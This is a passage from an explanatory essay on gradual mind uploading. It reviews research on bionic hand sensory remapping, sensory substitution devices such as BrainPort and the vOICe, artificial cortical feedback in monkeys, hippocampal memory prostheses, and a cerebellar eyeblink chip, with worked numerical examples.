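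Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues point out that the men may not have looked at the hand often enough to notice the mismatch. Fingers also tend to touch an object at about the same time, which could make it hard to tell which one caused the feeling, although this would not explain a touch on the palm. For the second man the mismatch was small, since he already felt the touch on the thumb. Deliberate training, with repeated stimulation while the person watches a touch at the desired spot, might work where everyday use did not. But if uploading relies on people adjusting through daily life, everyday use is the relevant test, and these men had a great deal of it.

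*Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms* did find change in people whose sensors already matched the places where they felt touch. Surgeons had rerouted the nerves of the missing hand to other skin, and small devices pressed that skin when the artificial hand touched something. After a period of home use, the share of tested spots that were sensitive to touch rose from 59 to 80 per cent in one person and from 79 to 92 per cent in another. It changed little in a third person, who served as a comparison. This suggests that regular use can fill in a map of the hand that is already correct. Both this result and the finding that use failed to move a wrong map fit Makin and Krakauer's view that adults can strengthen existing connections without rearranging the map.

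### Which mismatches the brain corrects

The brain seems best at correcting a mismatch when the signal still carries the necessary information and the person notices mistakes in daily life. Someone who mishears a word through a cochlear implant often finds out a moment later, when the sentence makes no sense. The listener therefore gets thousands of chances a day to learn what the shifted sounds mean.

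A voice that sounds too high causes no such mistakes once the words are clear, and most of Dorman's participants came to accept it. Because patients can get used to this kind of error, a patient's report that everything sounds normal is poor evidence that an encoder has reproduced the original sense.

Other mismatches persist. Practice cannot restore detail that never reaches the nervous system, such as fine pitch, though a zoom or a better encoder can sometimes supply it. The men with bionic hands also kept feeling touch in the wrong place, even though they could see where the contact was. The reason for this is less obvious. Perhaps the feeling didn't need to move, because a person can learn that a touch felt in the middle finger means contact with the thumb, and act on it correctly. The studies are small, and nobody has compared all these mismatches in the same people.

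An encoder should therefore get locations right from the start. This is straightforward with a few dozen electrodes, because clinicians can stimulate each one, ask the patient where the feeling is, and connect the electrode to the nearest sensor. The same method would be impractical for a complete artificial eye, because testing each of the million or so fibres in a single optic nerve for one minute would take nearly two years without breaks.

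## Sending information through another sense

People who used the bionic hands daily kept feeling touch in the wrong place, yet gradual remapping depends on the brain learning to interpret whatever signals a device sends. According to *How to actually switch to an artificial body*, engineers chose the sites for brain-controlled arms and for the tongue camera because they were easy to reach, and the brain then learned to interpret the signals. If so, surgeons would not have to find the proper place for each device or copy the natural signal, because the brain would adapt to the device's location and signal with practice.

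The oldest test of this idea is sensory substitution, which delivers information normally carried by one sense through another. The devices need no surgery, so researchers have tried very different ways of encoding the information, mostly with blind people.

### Pictures on the skin

In 1969 the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported on a converted dental chair with 400 Teflon tips in its back. A camera on a tripod filmed an object, and the tips pressed the image into the sitter's back. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* recounts how blind volunteers learned to tell vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines apart. With more practice, some could recognise simple objects and even faces. The system did badly outdoors, where the amount of detail easily overloaded its users, according to *Navigation Systems for the Blind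 and Visually Impaired*.

BrainPort, a later device of the same kind, uses the tongue. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the device reduces the picture to a grid of 20 by 20 points, as *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway* describes. An electrode for each point produces a tingle on the tongue that depends on how bright that part of the picture is. *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* attributes much of the difficulty in recognising patterns to the back of the tongue, which senses fine detail poorly, so adding electrodes there would probably help little.

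Other devices signal something that humans cannot sense. A compass belt has a ring of small motors, and the one nearest north vibrates, so the vibration moves around the waist as the wearer turns. The code carries a single number, the direction of north, and the wearer already knows what a direction is.

### Pictures turned into sound

The vOICe (the capitals stand for "Oh I see") turns camera images into sound. It scans each picture from left to right, so a column further to the right plays later. Height becomes pitch, and brightness becomes loudness. The sound also moves from the left ear to the right during the scan. While the scan is on column *j*, the sound is roughly

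*s*(*t*) = Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ sin(2π*f*ᵢ*t*)

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is the brightness of the square in row *i* and column *j*, and *f*ᵢ is the pitch for that row. A black square adds no sound.

Suppose a white letter E on a black background is drawn on a grid five squares wide and five high. The rows, from bottom to top, have pitches of 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, and the scan runs from left to right in one second. The upright of the E fills the first column, so all five pitches sound together. After that, only the pitches of the three horizontal bars continue. If someone turns the letter so that its bars point upwards, the sound is very different, because the lowest pitch plays throughout and the other four join it three times.

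| Time (seconds) | Bars pointing right | Bars pointing up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | All five pitches | All five pitches |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz | 250 Hz |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz | All five pitches |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz | 250 Hz |
| 0.8 to 1 | 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz | All five pitches |

The real system can use up to 25,344 squares. At that resolution, a room full of furniture produces many overlapping sounds, which beginners find hard to tell apart.

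Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, used this same letter to measure how much detail people can extract. They trained nine adults, blind from birth or soon after, in weekly two-hour sessions for an average of 73 hours (range 32.5 to 101). In a similar programme, *‘Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods* had trainees describe each picture and sometimes engrave what they imagined, so the trainer could check it.

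In the test, each participant heard an E and pressed a key to show which of four ways it pointed. The researchers made the letters smaller until the participant got no more than 60 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The results ranged from 20/600 to 20/200, and five of the nine participants did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. The median result, 20/360, is slightly sharper than the limit of about 20/420 set by the pixels of the PRIMA retinal chip without zoom. The vOICe camera also covered 66 degrees of the view, compared with PRIMA's 7.

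The sound repeated until the participant answered, which took about nine seconds on average for one large, clear letter with nothing around it. Nobody had told the participants to hurry, but someone who needed even a few seconds to recognise each object would struggle to cross a road. However, Striem-Amit and colleagues report that trainees could copy the posture of a person standing a few metres away and walk down crowded corridors without hitting obstacles, and that one trainee could recognise facial expressions.

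### Success in trials and use at home

The largest set of results, reported in *The Functional Performance of the BrainPort V100 Device* (Grant, Spencer and colleagues, 2016), comes from a year-long trial that supported the device's clearance in the United States in 2015. Participants received ten hours of training and then used the device in their everyday surroundings. In the main test, a softball, a mug, a plastic banana and a highlighter pen stood in a row on a black cloth, and the participant had to touch the one the tester named. Of the 57 people who finished the year, 52 passed by choosing correctly in at least half of 20 attempts.

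Someone guessing at random would get about five right and reach ten only about once in 70 tests, so the participants were getting information through the tongue. But a participant could pass while picking up the wrong object nearly half the time. In a harder test, 57.9 per cent of participants found a particular sign in a hallway.

A later version of the device helped people blinded by trauma do tasks that none of them could do without it. *Performance of real world functional tasks* reports that after a year, all of them could recognise a door and 94 per cent could follow a line, but only 71 per cent avoided obstacles and 41 per cent could find a sign.

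Use at home was modest. The US Food and Drug Administration's review, *De Novo Classification Request for BrainPort V100*, reports that 18 of the 75 people enrolled in the first trial left before it ended. If they are all counted as failures, the success rate on the object test falls from 91 to 69 per cent. The device's warnings mention limited data on use beyond an average of 250 to 400 minutes a month, which suggests that the typical participant used it for no more than 8 to 13 minutes a day. The women with cochlear implants in Dorman's study wore theirs for 11.5 hours a day.

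Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, judged that these devices had had only limited success among blind people after some 50 years of research. This is partly for practical reasons. BrainPort users hold the electrodes in the mouth, so they can't talk or eat while using it, and the vOICe's sounds compete with the sounds that blind people rely on to get around. The regulator cleared BrainPort only as an addition to a cane or guide dog. Nobody has published a count of how many buyers still use such devices years later.

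Low use is a serious problem for gradual uploading because a patient would have to depend on each device all day, and people seldom do that when an old method is quicker.

### Why it helps to move the camera

Bach-y-Rita's volunteers improved when they could point the camera themselves, probably in part because a person who causes a movement can predict how the signal should change. If a vOICe user turns the camera slightly to the left, the E shifts to the right in the picture, so the first burst of five pitches arrives later. Anything that does not change as expected must have moved on its own. *The co-constitution of the self and the world* describes how blind or blindfolded people who actively use a tactile device come to perceive an object at a distance, although the device touches only their skin.

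BrainPort training relies on the same link. Trainees reach for something and touch it, then notice how the device makes it feel on the tongue. In *Length and orientation constancy learning in 2-dimensions with auditory sensory substitution*, a study of the vOICe, 12 blindfolded sighted people and four blind people practised constancy, the ability to recognise that a line has kept its length or angle when one's view of it changes. They trained for about an hour a day over 8 to 10 days. The study stresses the importance of movements that the users started themselves.

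People can learn simple patterns without moving, though. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011), in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, pressed lines of dots into the palms of 18 blind people for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months. The participants had to keep their hands still. At the start they missed 15 per cent of the lines and got the direction of another 7 per cent wrong. By the end, each kind of error was below 1 per cent. Movement probably matters more for a sense of objects out in the world than for recognising a pattern on the skin.

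### Seeing or reading

One writer on gradual remapping thinks the tongue display works much like seeing, but at very low resolution. Deroy and Auvray think it is closer to reading. The difference matters for uploading because a person who sees through a device has gained something like a sense, while a person who reads through it has gained a skill that depends on senses and concepts they already have.

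A child learning to read already knows spoken words and learns to link letters to them, so reading is a second route to meaning, built on speech. Deroy and Auvray argue that sensory substitution also builds on existing abilities in this way. A vOICe user who recognises a right angle from its sound already knows what a right angle is. Users also learn to recognise new objects faster when those objects belong to the categories they trained on, which suggests that they draw on what they know as well as on what they hear.

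Performance also falls short of ordinary perception in ways that fit the comparison. Nobody has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. Shapes that would be pleasant or upsetting to see do not carry the same feelings through a device. (Deroy and Auvray concede that people who gain sight after a lifetime of blindness describe a similar flatness at first.)

The acuity test can't settle the matter, because someone could pass it by learning a rule, such as "all the pitches first, then three steady tones, means pointing right". In *How well do you see what you hear?*, Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) found that blindfolded sighted people who had never used the vOICe scored well above chance on an acuity test. They improved markedly on a second attempt, and people with more musical training tended to do better. At least at this early stage, the skill seems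 to depend largely on careful listening.

The argument that users of these devices see relies heavily on their own reports. One of the first came from G. Guarniero, a blind philosophy student who trained with Bach-y-Rita's equipment. He wrote that once he had learned to scan, "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". Objects came to have a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth. Deroy and Auvray point out that philosophers have built a great deal on this one report, though Guarniero was hardly a naive participant. When other researchers asked blindfolded vOICe users about the experience, many said it was more visual when they were locating things and more like hearing when they were identifying them. Some compared it to sonar.

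BrainPort's users and makers have been cautious too. "This device does not give you your sight," Mike Jernigan said in The Scientist's *tasty visuals*. The manufacturer, quoted in the medical device trade magazine MD+DI, compared BrainPort to a "400 point refreshable Braille display", which is close to Deroy and Auvray's view.

Brain scans give the other side some support. Deroy and Auvray discuss work by Amedi and colleagues on a brain area that normally responds to the shapes of objects, whether seen or touched. The area became active when expert vOICe users worked out an object's shape from its sound, but not when people had memorised which sound went with which object. The experts were therefore extracting shape, although this would also be true of a very fluent reader.

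Reading is the better description of what most users have achieved so far. Deroy and Auvray go further and suggest that the limits are built into sensory substitution. This claim is harder to accept, because even the best-trained group in the acuity study had practised for only about as many hours as a person is awake in a week. Nobody knows what effect ten years of constant use would have on someone who began as an adult.

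### Touch that produces light, and the reverse

In the last three weeks of Ortiz's training, seven of the 18 blind participants said they had begun to see light when the lines touched their palms. The lights became lines that nearly always matched the direction of the touch. For four of the seven, the feeling in the hand faded as the light grew stronger. "I see it but I do no longer feel it in my hand," one boy said.

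Scalp recordings showed visual cortex activity in these seven people after training, but not in the others. Three of the seven had no remaining sight, so leftover vision cannot explain every case. But none of the four people blind from birth saw anything, nor did the ten sighted people who did the same training blindfolded. The experience may therefore depend on having once had a working visual system. It also seems unnecessary for the task, since the blind people who saw no light became accurate too.

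Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, trained blind people to use a tongue display, then held a magnetic coil over the back of the head to make neurons in the visual cortex fire. In a sighted person, this usually produces flashes of light. Some of the trained blind people instead felt touch on the tongue, at a spot that depended on where the coil was. According to Deroy and Auvray, this happened to three of eight people who had lost their sight early and one of five who had lost it later. None had felt it before training. Sighted people who had trained blindfolded and become just as good with the display did not feel it.

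Reading Braille has a similar effect. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007) reports that stimulating the visual cortex made some blind people feel touch in their fingers. Stimulation worked at more places on the cortex in those who read more Braille each day and read it faster. The paper suggests that signals reach the visual cortex through a chain of existing connections from the touch cortex. If so, practice may have strengthened an old route rather than created a new one, as Makin and Krakauer would expect.

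These results suggest that a device attached to the visual cortex may not produce vision. In someone whose visual cortex has long received signals from touch, an implant there might cause a tingle on the tongue instead of spots of light. A surgeon planning a late stage of uploading would have to consider how earlier devices had changed that part of the brain.

### An arbitrary signal inside the brain

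Sensory substitution sends information through healthy skin or ears, whose signals the nervous system already sorts well. In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) tested whether an animal could learn a new code delivered straight to the brain. They studied proprioception, the sense of where one's body is. People move less well when they lose either this sense or sight, according to UCSF's *Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs within Reach* (2014).

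Two monkeys had to reach for a target without seeing it or their own arm. They could find the target in two ways. The first was to watch a field of dots drift across a screen in the direction the hand needed to go. The researchers made this cue less reliable by lowering its coherence, the share of dots moving the same way.

The second cue was electrical. The researchers chose eight electrodes in each monkey's touch cortex and assigned each one a direction, spaced evenly around a circle. If the target lay to the right, the electrode for "right" pulsed fastest and those for neighbouring directions pulsed more slowly. The overall pulse rate across all eight indicated the distance to the target. The signal changed as the hand moved. Most of the nearby neurons normally responded to light touch on the skin, so before training a current there would not have told the monkey which way to move.

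The monkeys first received both cues together. Over many sessions, the researchers lowered the coherence of the dots, so the animals had more and more reason to pay attention to the stimulation. The researchers then ran trials with no useful dots, using larger targets at first and later shrinking them to the normal radius of 12 millimetres.

Both monkeys learned to reach accurately using stimulation alone. Their first movement reflected the distance to the target as well as its direction, and they corrected their errors on the way. According to one reader's notes on *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, they did better with the stimulation and the dots together than with the dots alone whenever coherence was below 50 per cent.

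### Weighting two senses by reliability

The monkeys also combined the two cues about as well as possible. Suppose vision puts the target at an angle *x*ᵥ, with errors that have a standard deviation of σᵥ, and stimulation puts it at *x*ₛ, with errors of σₛ. If the errors are independent, a weighted average *wx*ᵥ + (1 − *w*)*x*ₛ has a variance of

*w*²σᵥ² + (1 − *w*)²σₛ²

This is smallest when

*w* = (1/σᵥ²) ÷ (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₛ²)

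So each cue should count in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose that the dots are clear, with σᵥ = 10 degrees, and that the stimulation is vaguer, with σₛ = 20. Then

*w* = (1/100) ÷ (1/100 + 1/400) = 0.8

If vision puts the target at 30 degrees and stimulation puts it at 40, the best estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 degrees. Its standard deviation is √80, or about 8.9 degrees, only slightly lower than with vision alone.

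If the dots become so disordered that σᵥ rises to 40 degrees, the weight on vision drops to 0.2 and the best estimate moves to 38 degrees. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 17.9 degrees, less than half the 40 degrees from vision alone. This explains why stimulation helped the monkeys mainly when the dots were disordered.

Dadarlat and colleagues estimated how much weight each monkey gave each cue from the angle at which it started its reach. One monkey tended to start at a slightly different angle depending on which cue it had, so its starting angle with both cues showed which one it was relying on. As the dots became clearer, it shifted from stimulation towards vision, much as the formula predicts. The other monkey started at similar angles with either cue, so its results agreed with the formula but tested the weights only weakly. The variability of its reaches also fitted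 the prediction.

Dadarlat's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses*, reports two further experiments. In the first, she shifted the stimulation so that it disagreed with vision and rewarded the monkey for following vision. The monkey's interpretation of the stimulation came to agree with vision again. In the second, random errors in the stimulation made the monkey's estimates from it less precise. Unlike the men with bionic hands, the monkey had to interpret the signal correctly to earn a reward, which may be why its mismatch did not last. Its success does not show where it felt the stimulation.

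There is also some evidence in people. *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information* (Risso, Valle and colleagues, 2019) describes one person who combined vision with artificial touch from nerve stimulation in this optimal way.

### Codes and places that do not work

Some codes can't be learned in practice. In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback* (2023), Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues trained mice to move a virtual cursor with neurons in their motor cortex, and conveyed the cursor's position by stimulating their touch cortex. The mice learned the task when the stimulated spot moved smoothly across the cortex, but not when it jumped about.

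Dadarlat's monkeys learned to use signals from electrodes arranged in no natural order. They may have succeeded because they had a clear visual signal to learn from and because the pulse rates changed smoothly as the hand moved. An engineer would be wise to keep the pulse rates changing smoothly.

Where the signal arrives in the brain also matters. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* reviews experiments in which monkeys learned to use patterns of stimulation in the touch cortex to find food or to tell identical-looking targets apart. In a control experiment, stimulating the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to combine the senses and plan movements, did not work. One failure does not show that the area can never accept a signal, but gradual remapping would need sites like it for its later devices. The claim that the brain can learn a signal "wherever" it arrives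 has little support outside the senses and the brain areas that serve them.

### The processing behind the signal

The monkey experiment is the most encouraging evidence here for uploading. Eight electrodes and an invented code gave the monkey useful information, which its brain treated much like information from a natural sense. An artificial body could probably send the brain the positions of its joints in the same way, without engineers first working out how a biological arm does it.

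The weighting rule also suggests how to introduce such a device. While a patient still has good eyesight, the brain will give little weight to a rough artificial signal, and the patient may hardly use it. One proposal for gradual remapping would have people rely on an image-recognition device and use their own vision only in critical situations. The researchers did something similar when they gradually scrambled the dots. But a patient who relies on the device this way has to accept worse information for as long as it is less reliable than the eye.

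Learning to use a new signal is a much smaller step than transferring the brain's processing of that signal to a machine. In the monkey experiment, the computer did one small calculation that the brain normally does, finding the direction and distance from the hand to the target. Engineers could program it because they knew exactly what the answer should be, and the answer was only two numbers. The monkey's brain did the rest. It learned what the pulses meant, judged how far to trust them, combined them with vision and planned the reach. Similarly, when a blind person recognizes the letter E in a burst of tones, the brain does the interpreting. If a surgeon removed the tissue that does this work, better signals from the sensors would not replace it.

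## Replacing a circuit inside the brain

The monkeys that learned to reach using artificial signals still did most of the processing in their own brains. At the next stage, a device would take over some of that processing. It would have to read spikes from living tissue, compute what the missing circuit would have sent, and deliver the result to the next piece of tissue in time to be useful.

*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that a device between two brain regions has neural signals at both ends, unlike an artificial arm or ear, which has one end in the outside world. The patient can do little to help check the device, because people aren't aware of the spikes in their own hippocampus. The best guide to the right output is what the healthy circuit produces, so engineers have to record the circuit's inputs and outputs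 while it still works.

The delay between reading and stimulating also matters, because activity in the hippocampus rises and falls four to eight times a second. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 20 milliseconds as the usual target for this delay. At eight cycles a second, 20 milliseconds is about a sixth of a cycle. Across five such devices in a row, the delays could add up to 100 milliseconds, or most of a cycle, so the series might fail even if each device works well on its own.

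### A memory task with the pathway blocked

In 2011, Theodore Berger's team reported a device that bridged two regions of the rat hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Signals normally run from CA3 to CA1.

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes the memory task the team used. A lever appears on the left or right, and the rat presses it. The rat then has to wait for up to 30 seconds and poke its nose into a detector on the opposite wall. When both levers appear, the rat has to press the one it did not press before. Rats make more mistakes as the wait gets longer.

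Berger's team recorded spikes in CA3 and CA1 while the rat did the task normally, and fitted a model that predicted the CA1 spikes from the CA3 spikes. They then used a drug to block the pathway between the two recording sites, which would normally have prevented the rat from doing the task. The device read the spikes in CA3, computed the spikes CA1 should have produced and stimulated CA1 to match. With the device's help, the rat could do the task.

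Because the drug had disabled the natural route, this is good evidence that the device carried the missing information. The rat only had to remember left or right, so the device had little information to carry. The electrodes also sampled only a small proportion of the neurons in the area. Bamford thought a rat with such a device would almost certainly behave differently from a normal one once it was free to do other things.

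He also noted that nobody had reported trying one rat's settings in another rat, so it was unclear whether the device had captured anything individual. In 2013, researchers tried something close to this by stimulating the hippocampus of untrained rats with firing patterns taken from trained ones. *Delaying memory decline* reports that the untrained rats' working memory improved, so at least part of the code is shared between rats. A shared code could help patients whose own tissue is already damaged, but it also means a device can improve performance without containing anything personal.

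### How the model predicts spikes

The team's multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model predicts the spikes of several output neurons from those of several input neurons. It divides time into short steps. Let *x*ₙ(*t*) be 1 if input neuron *n* in CA3 fires at step *t*, and 0 if it does not. Let *y*(*t*) record the spikes of one output neuron in CA1 in the same way. For that output neuron, the model calculates a hidden quantity *w*, which plays much the same role as the voltage inside a cell:

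*w*(*t*) = *k*₀ + Σ *k*ₙ(τ) *x*ₙ(*t* − τ) + Σ *c*ₙₘ(τ, τ′) *x*ₙ(*t* − τ) *x*ₘ(*t* − τ′) + Σ *h*(τ) *y*(*t* − τ) + ε(*t*)

The neuron fires whenever *w* reaches a threshold θ. The terms are:

- *k*₀ is the resting level.
- *k*ₙ(τ) is the effect of a single spike that input neuron *n* fired τ steps ago.
- *c*ₙₘ(τ, τ′) is the extra effect of two input spikes together, beyond what each does alone.
- *h*(τ) is the effect of the output neuron's own recent spikes, which often make it less likely to fire again at once.
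- ε is random noise with a standard deviation of σ.

Suppose that *k*₀ = 0, θ = 1 and σ = 0.25. A recent spike from neuron A adds 0.4 to *w*, one from neuron B adds 0.3, and recent spikes from both add a further 0.5. The probability that the output neuron fires is the probability that *w* plus the noise reaches the threshold.

| Recent activity | *w* before noise | Chance of a spike |
|---|---:|---:|
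| A alone | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| A and B, without the pair term | 0.7 | 12% |
| A and B, with the pair term | 1.2 | 79% |
| A and B, but the output neuron has just fired (*h* = −0.6) | 0.6 | 5% |

A model without pair terms would miss most of the spikes that A and B cause together. But with 16 input neurons and 100 past time steps, each output neuron needs 1,600 weights for single spikes and about 1.28 million for pairs. Modellers therefore build each curve from a few standard shapes. With three shapes per input neuron, the numbers fall to 48 and 1,176.

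In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) call this a "black box" approach because it compresses the behaviour of a complex circuit without anyone needing to know how the circuit works. But the weights depend entirely on the recordings, and in the devices built so far they stay fixed once set.

### Memory stimulation in people

After testing the method in rats, the researchers tried it in four macaques, which had to remember the shape and position of an icon, according to Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis*. Robert Hampson and colleagues published the first human results in 2018. Their patients had severe epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. When the team stimulated CA1 with each patient's own modelled patterns, performance on a picture-memory task rose by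 37 per cent over baseline, according to USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The increase is relative, so someone who would have remembered 60 pictures out of 100 would remember about 82.

Only eight patients took part in that trial, and Mo and colleagues warn that later writers have over-generalised from such small groups. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) analysed 25 people from the same pool of patients. Two days after surgery, the team recorded from CA3 and CA1 while each patient memorised pictures. In a later session, the patients saw new pictures. For a third of these, the team stimulated the hippocampus with a pattern that a model linked to successful memory. For another third, they used a random pattern or one meant for a different kind of picture, and for the rest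 they gave no stimulation. At least 15 minutes after the session, the patients tried to recognise the pictures.

| Patients | Number | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder injuries | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

Roeder and colleagues conclude that the stimulation helped patients with brain injuries more than the others, but in these combined figures all three groups gained about ten percentage points. The groups differed more clearly in the harm done by the wrong pattern, which was greater in patients with brain injuries. The average may also overstate the benefit. Some patients received fixed patterns for particular kinds of picture, and the team left out the results for buildings because the patterns for buildings always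 made recognition worse.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at these fixed patterns. The original model computes its output live from CA3 activity, regardless of what the patient is looking at. For the fixed patterns, the team searched each patient's recordings for activity specific to animals, buildings, plants, tools or vehicles. They then played back the "animal" pattern, for example, while the patient looked at an animal.

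With the right pattern, recognition improved significantly in nine of 67 combinations of patient and category and got worse in five. With a pattern from the wrong category, it improved in seven and got worse in nine. Nearly all the gains with the right pattern were in patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain. Each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with the right pattern, so the study had roughly a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. Twelve of its 14 patients had also been in the 2022 analysis. Together the two studies suggest that the pattern matters, but they are far from showing that anyone can write a chosen memory into a human hippocampus.

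In Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder compares the method to a waiter who lifts a whole tray by supporting part of it with his fingers. The comparison is apt, as the human work is still far from replacement. Nobody had blocked the patients' natural pathway. They received stimulation only while learning the pictures and recognised them later without it, so their own tissue must have stored and retrieved the memories. A test of replacement would need a person whose CA3–CA1 pathway no longer worked, and whose memory failed again when the device was off. The 2022 study similarly argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus, since other kinds of stimulation may stop working once enough of the network is gone.

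Other memory implants are even further from replacement. Kahana and Rizzuto, in *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, describe software that predicts momentary memory lapses and uses those predictions to control stimulation. This may help a working hippocampus, but it does none of the hippocampus's computing. In *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, Song (2026), who has worked on the MIMO models for years, considers it an open question whether writing even a detailed code into the hippocampus would produce a real experience of remembering.

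### A blink learned by a chip

Unlike the hippocampal device, the cerebellar device in rats could learn. It took over eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly hears a sound shortly before a puff of air hits its eye, and eventually blinks when it hears the sound. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* summarises the evidence that this learning depends on the cerebellum. Animals can still learn to blink at the sound after losing the cortex and the rest of the forebrain's outer division, but not after losing only the cerebellum.

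Prueckl and colleagues described an early version in 2011, in *Behavioral rehabilitation of the eye closure reflex in senescent rats*. One electrode picked up the sound signal on its way into the cerebellum, and another the signal from the air puff. A computer model processed both, and a third electrode stimulated the nerve cells that close the eye. *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues, 2014) showed that a rat connected to such a model could learn a blink, keep it and lose it again. Hogri and colleagues then put the essential parts on a small, low-power chip and connected it to three rats.

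In a real cerebellum, Purkinje cells hold back the neurons that trigger the blink. When a sound and a puff arrive together, the connections that let the sound excite the Purkinje cells grow weaker. On later trials the Purkinje cells fall silent sooner and release the blink earlier. Hogri's chip reduces this to one artificial synapse with a weight *w*. When the chip detects the sound, a signal starts at *w* and declines, and the chip triggers a blink when the signal drops below a threshold θ. If the signal declines steadily at rate *s*, the blink comes at

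*t* = (*w* − θ) ÷ *s*

Suppose θ = 10 and the signal falls by 1 every 10 milliseconds. At first *w* = 60, so the blink would come after 500 milliseconds, but the sound lasts only 400, so there is no blink. Each pairing of sound and puff lowers *w* by 1 and brings the crossing point 10 milliseconds closer. After 20 pairings, the crossing point is at 300 milliseconds, which is when the puff begins.

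The chip also needs a way to stop there. The stimulation that triggers a blink swamps the recording electrodes, so the chip cannot detect a puff for 150 milliseconds afterward. If the blink comes too early, the chip registers a sound without a puff and raises *w* again. Hogri and colleagues used this interference, a nuisance in most devices, to imitate how the cerebellum blocks the puff signal once the animal has learned to expect it. When they stopped delivering puffs, *w* climbed and the blink normally disappeared.

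The results varied between rats. In the best case, the first blink came on the 53rd trial, and by the last third of training the chip produced a blink on 45 per cent of trials, on average 313 milliseconds after the sound began. In another rat, the chip detected only 40 per cent of the sounds and 29 per cent of the puffs, and the blink rate reached 22.5 per cent. In the third, the chip often detected puffs that had not happened, and the rat blinked too early and never completely lost the response. All three chips followed the same learning rule, so the differences came largely from the quality of the recordings.

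The rats were under deep anaesthesia, which prevents their own brains from learning or producing this kind of blink. In an awake animal with a damaged cerebellum, other regions can partly compensate, so it would be harder to tell how much the chip had done. But an awake brain is also noisier, and this experiment doesn't show whether the chip could detect the right signals there. The chip had one adjustable synapse, while the natural version of this learning may involve hundreds of thousands or even millions. The chip controlled when the rat blinked but not how strongly. Going by the number and spacing of the trials, each rat used it for about 20 minutes.

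### Bridges between cortical areas

David Guggenmos and colleagues reported a simpler device in 2013. They damaged the primary motor cortex of rats, which made it harder for the animals to reach for and grasp food. The injury also disrupted communication between the motor areas and the touch cortex. Each time the device detected a spike in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, it delivered a pulse to the touch cortex. The rats improved greatly within a week, and by two weeks their reaching was as good as before the injury.

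The bridge sent one pulse for each spike rather than computing what the motor cortex had computed, and the remaining brain did the other processing. The bridge may have worked by changing the brain rather than by becoming a permanent part of it. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes an earlier experiment by Jackson and colleagues, who implanted a similar device in the motor cortex of monkeys. For two days, every spike at one site triggered a pulse at a second site. Afterwards, stimulating the first site also activated the muscle that the second site controlled, so the link between the two sites had apparently grown stronger.

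General excitation may also have contributed. *The impact of closed-loop intracortical stimulation on neural activity* reports that spike-triggered stimulation in anaesthetised rats with similar injuries raised the overall firing rate and made neurons fire more in bursts. If the rats in the 2013 experiment recovered because their existing connections grew stronger, the bridge was a good treatment but provides little evidence about whether a device can permanently replace cortex.

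Brains can also learn to use a connection that starts at an arbitrary site. In *Bypassing stroke-damaged neural pathways via a neural interface induces targeted cortical adaptation*, researchers connected the cortex of monkeys directly to the muscles of a hand that a stroke had paralysed. Activity first rose across a wide area of cortex, then became concentrated around the site that controlled the muscles. When the researchers moved the connection to a different site, the process began again. This resembles how monkeys learn a new cursor decoder, and it depends on healthy cortex.

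### Electronic neurons in crustacean circuits

The experiments closest to Moravec's and Chalmers' proposals use crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of nerve cells in these animals drives the stomach muscles in a regular rhythm and keeps working in a dish after dissection. Researchers can identify each cell and connect it to an artificial one so that the two affect each other's voltage.

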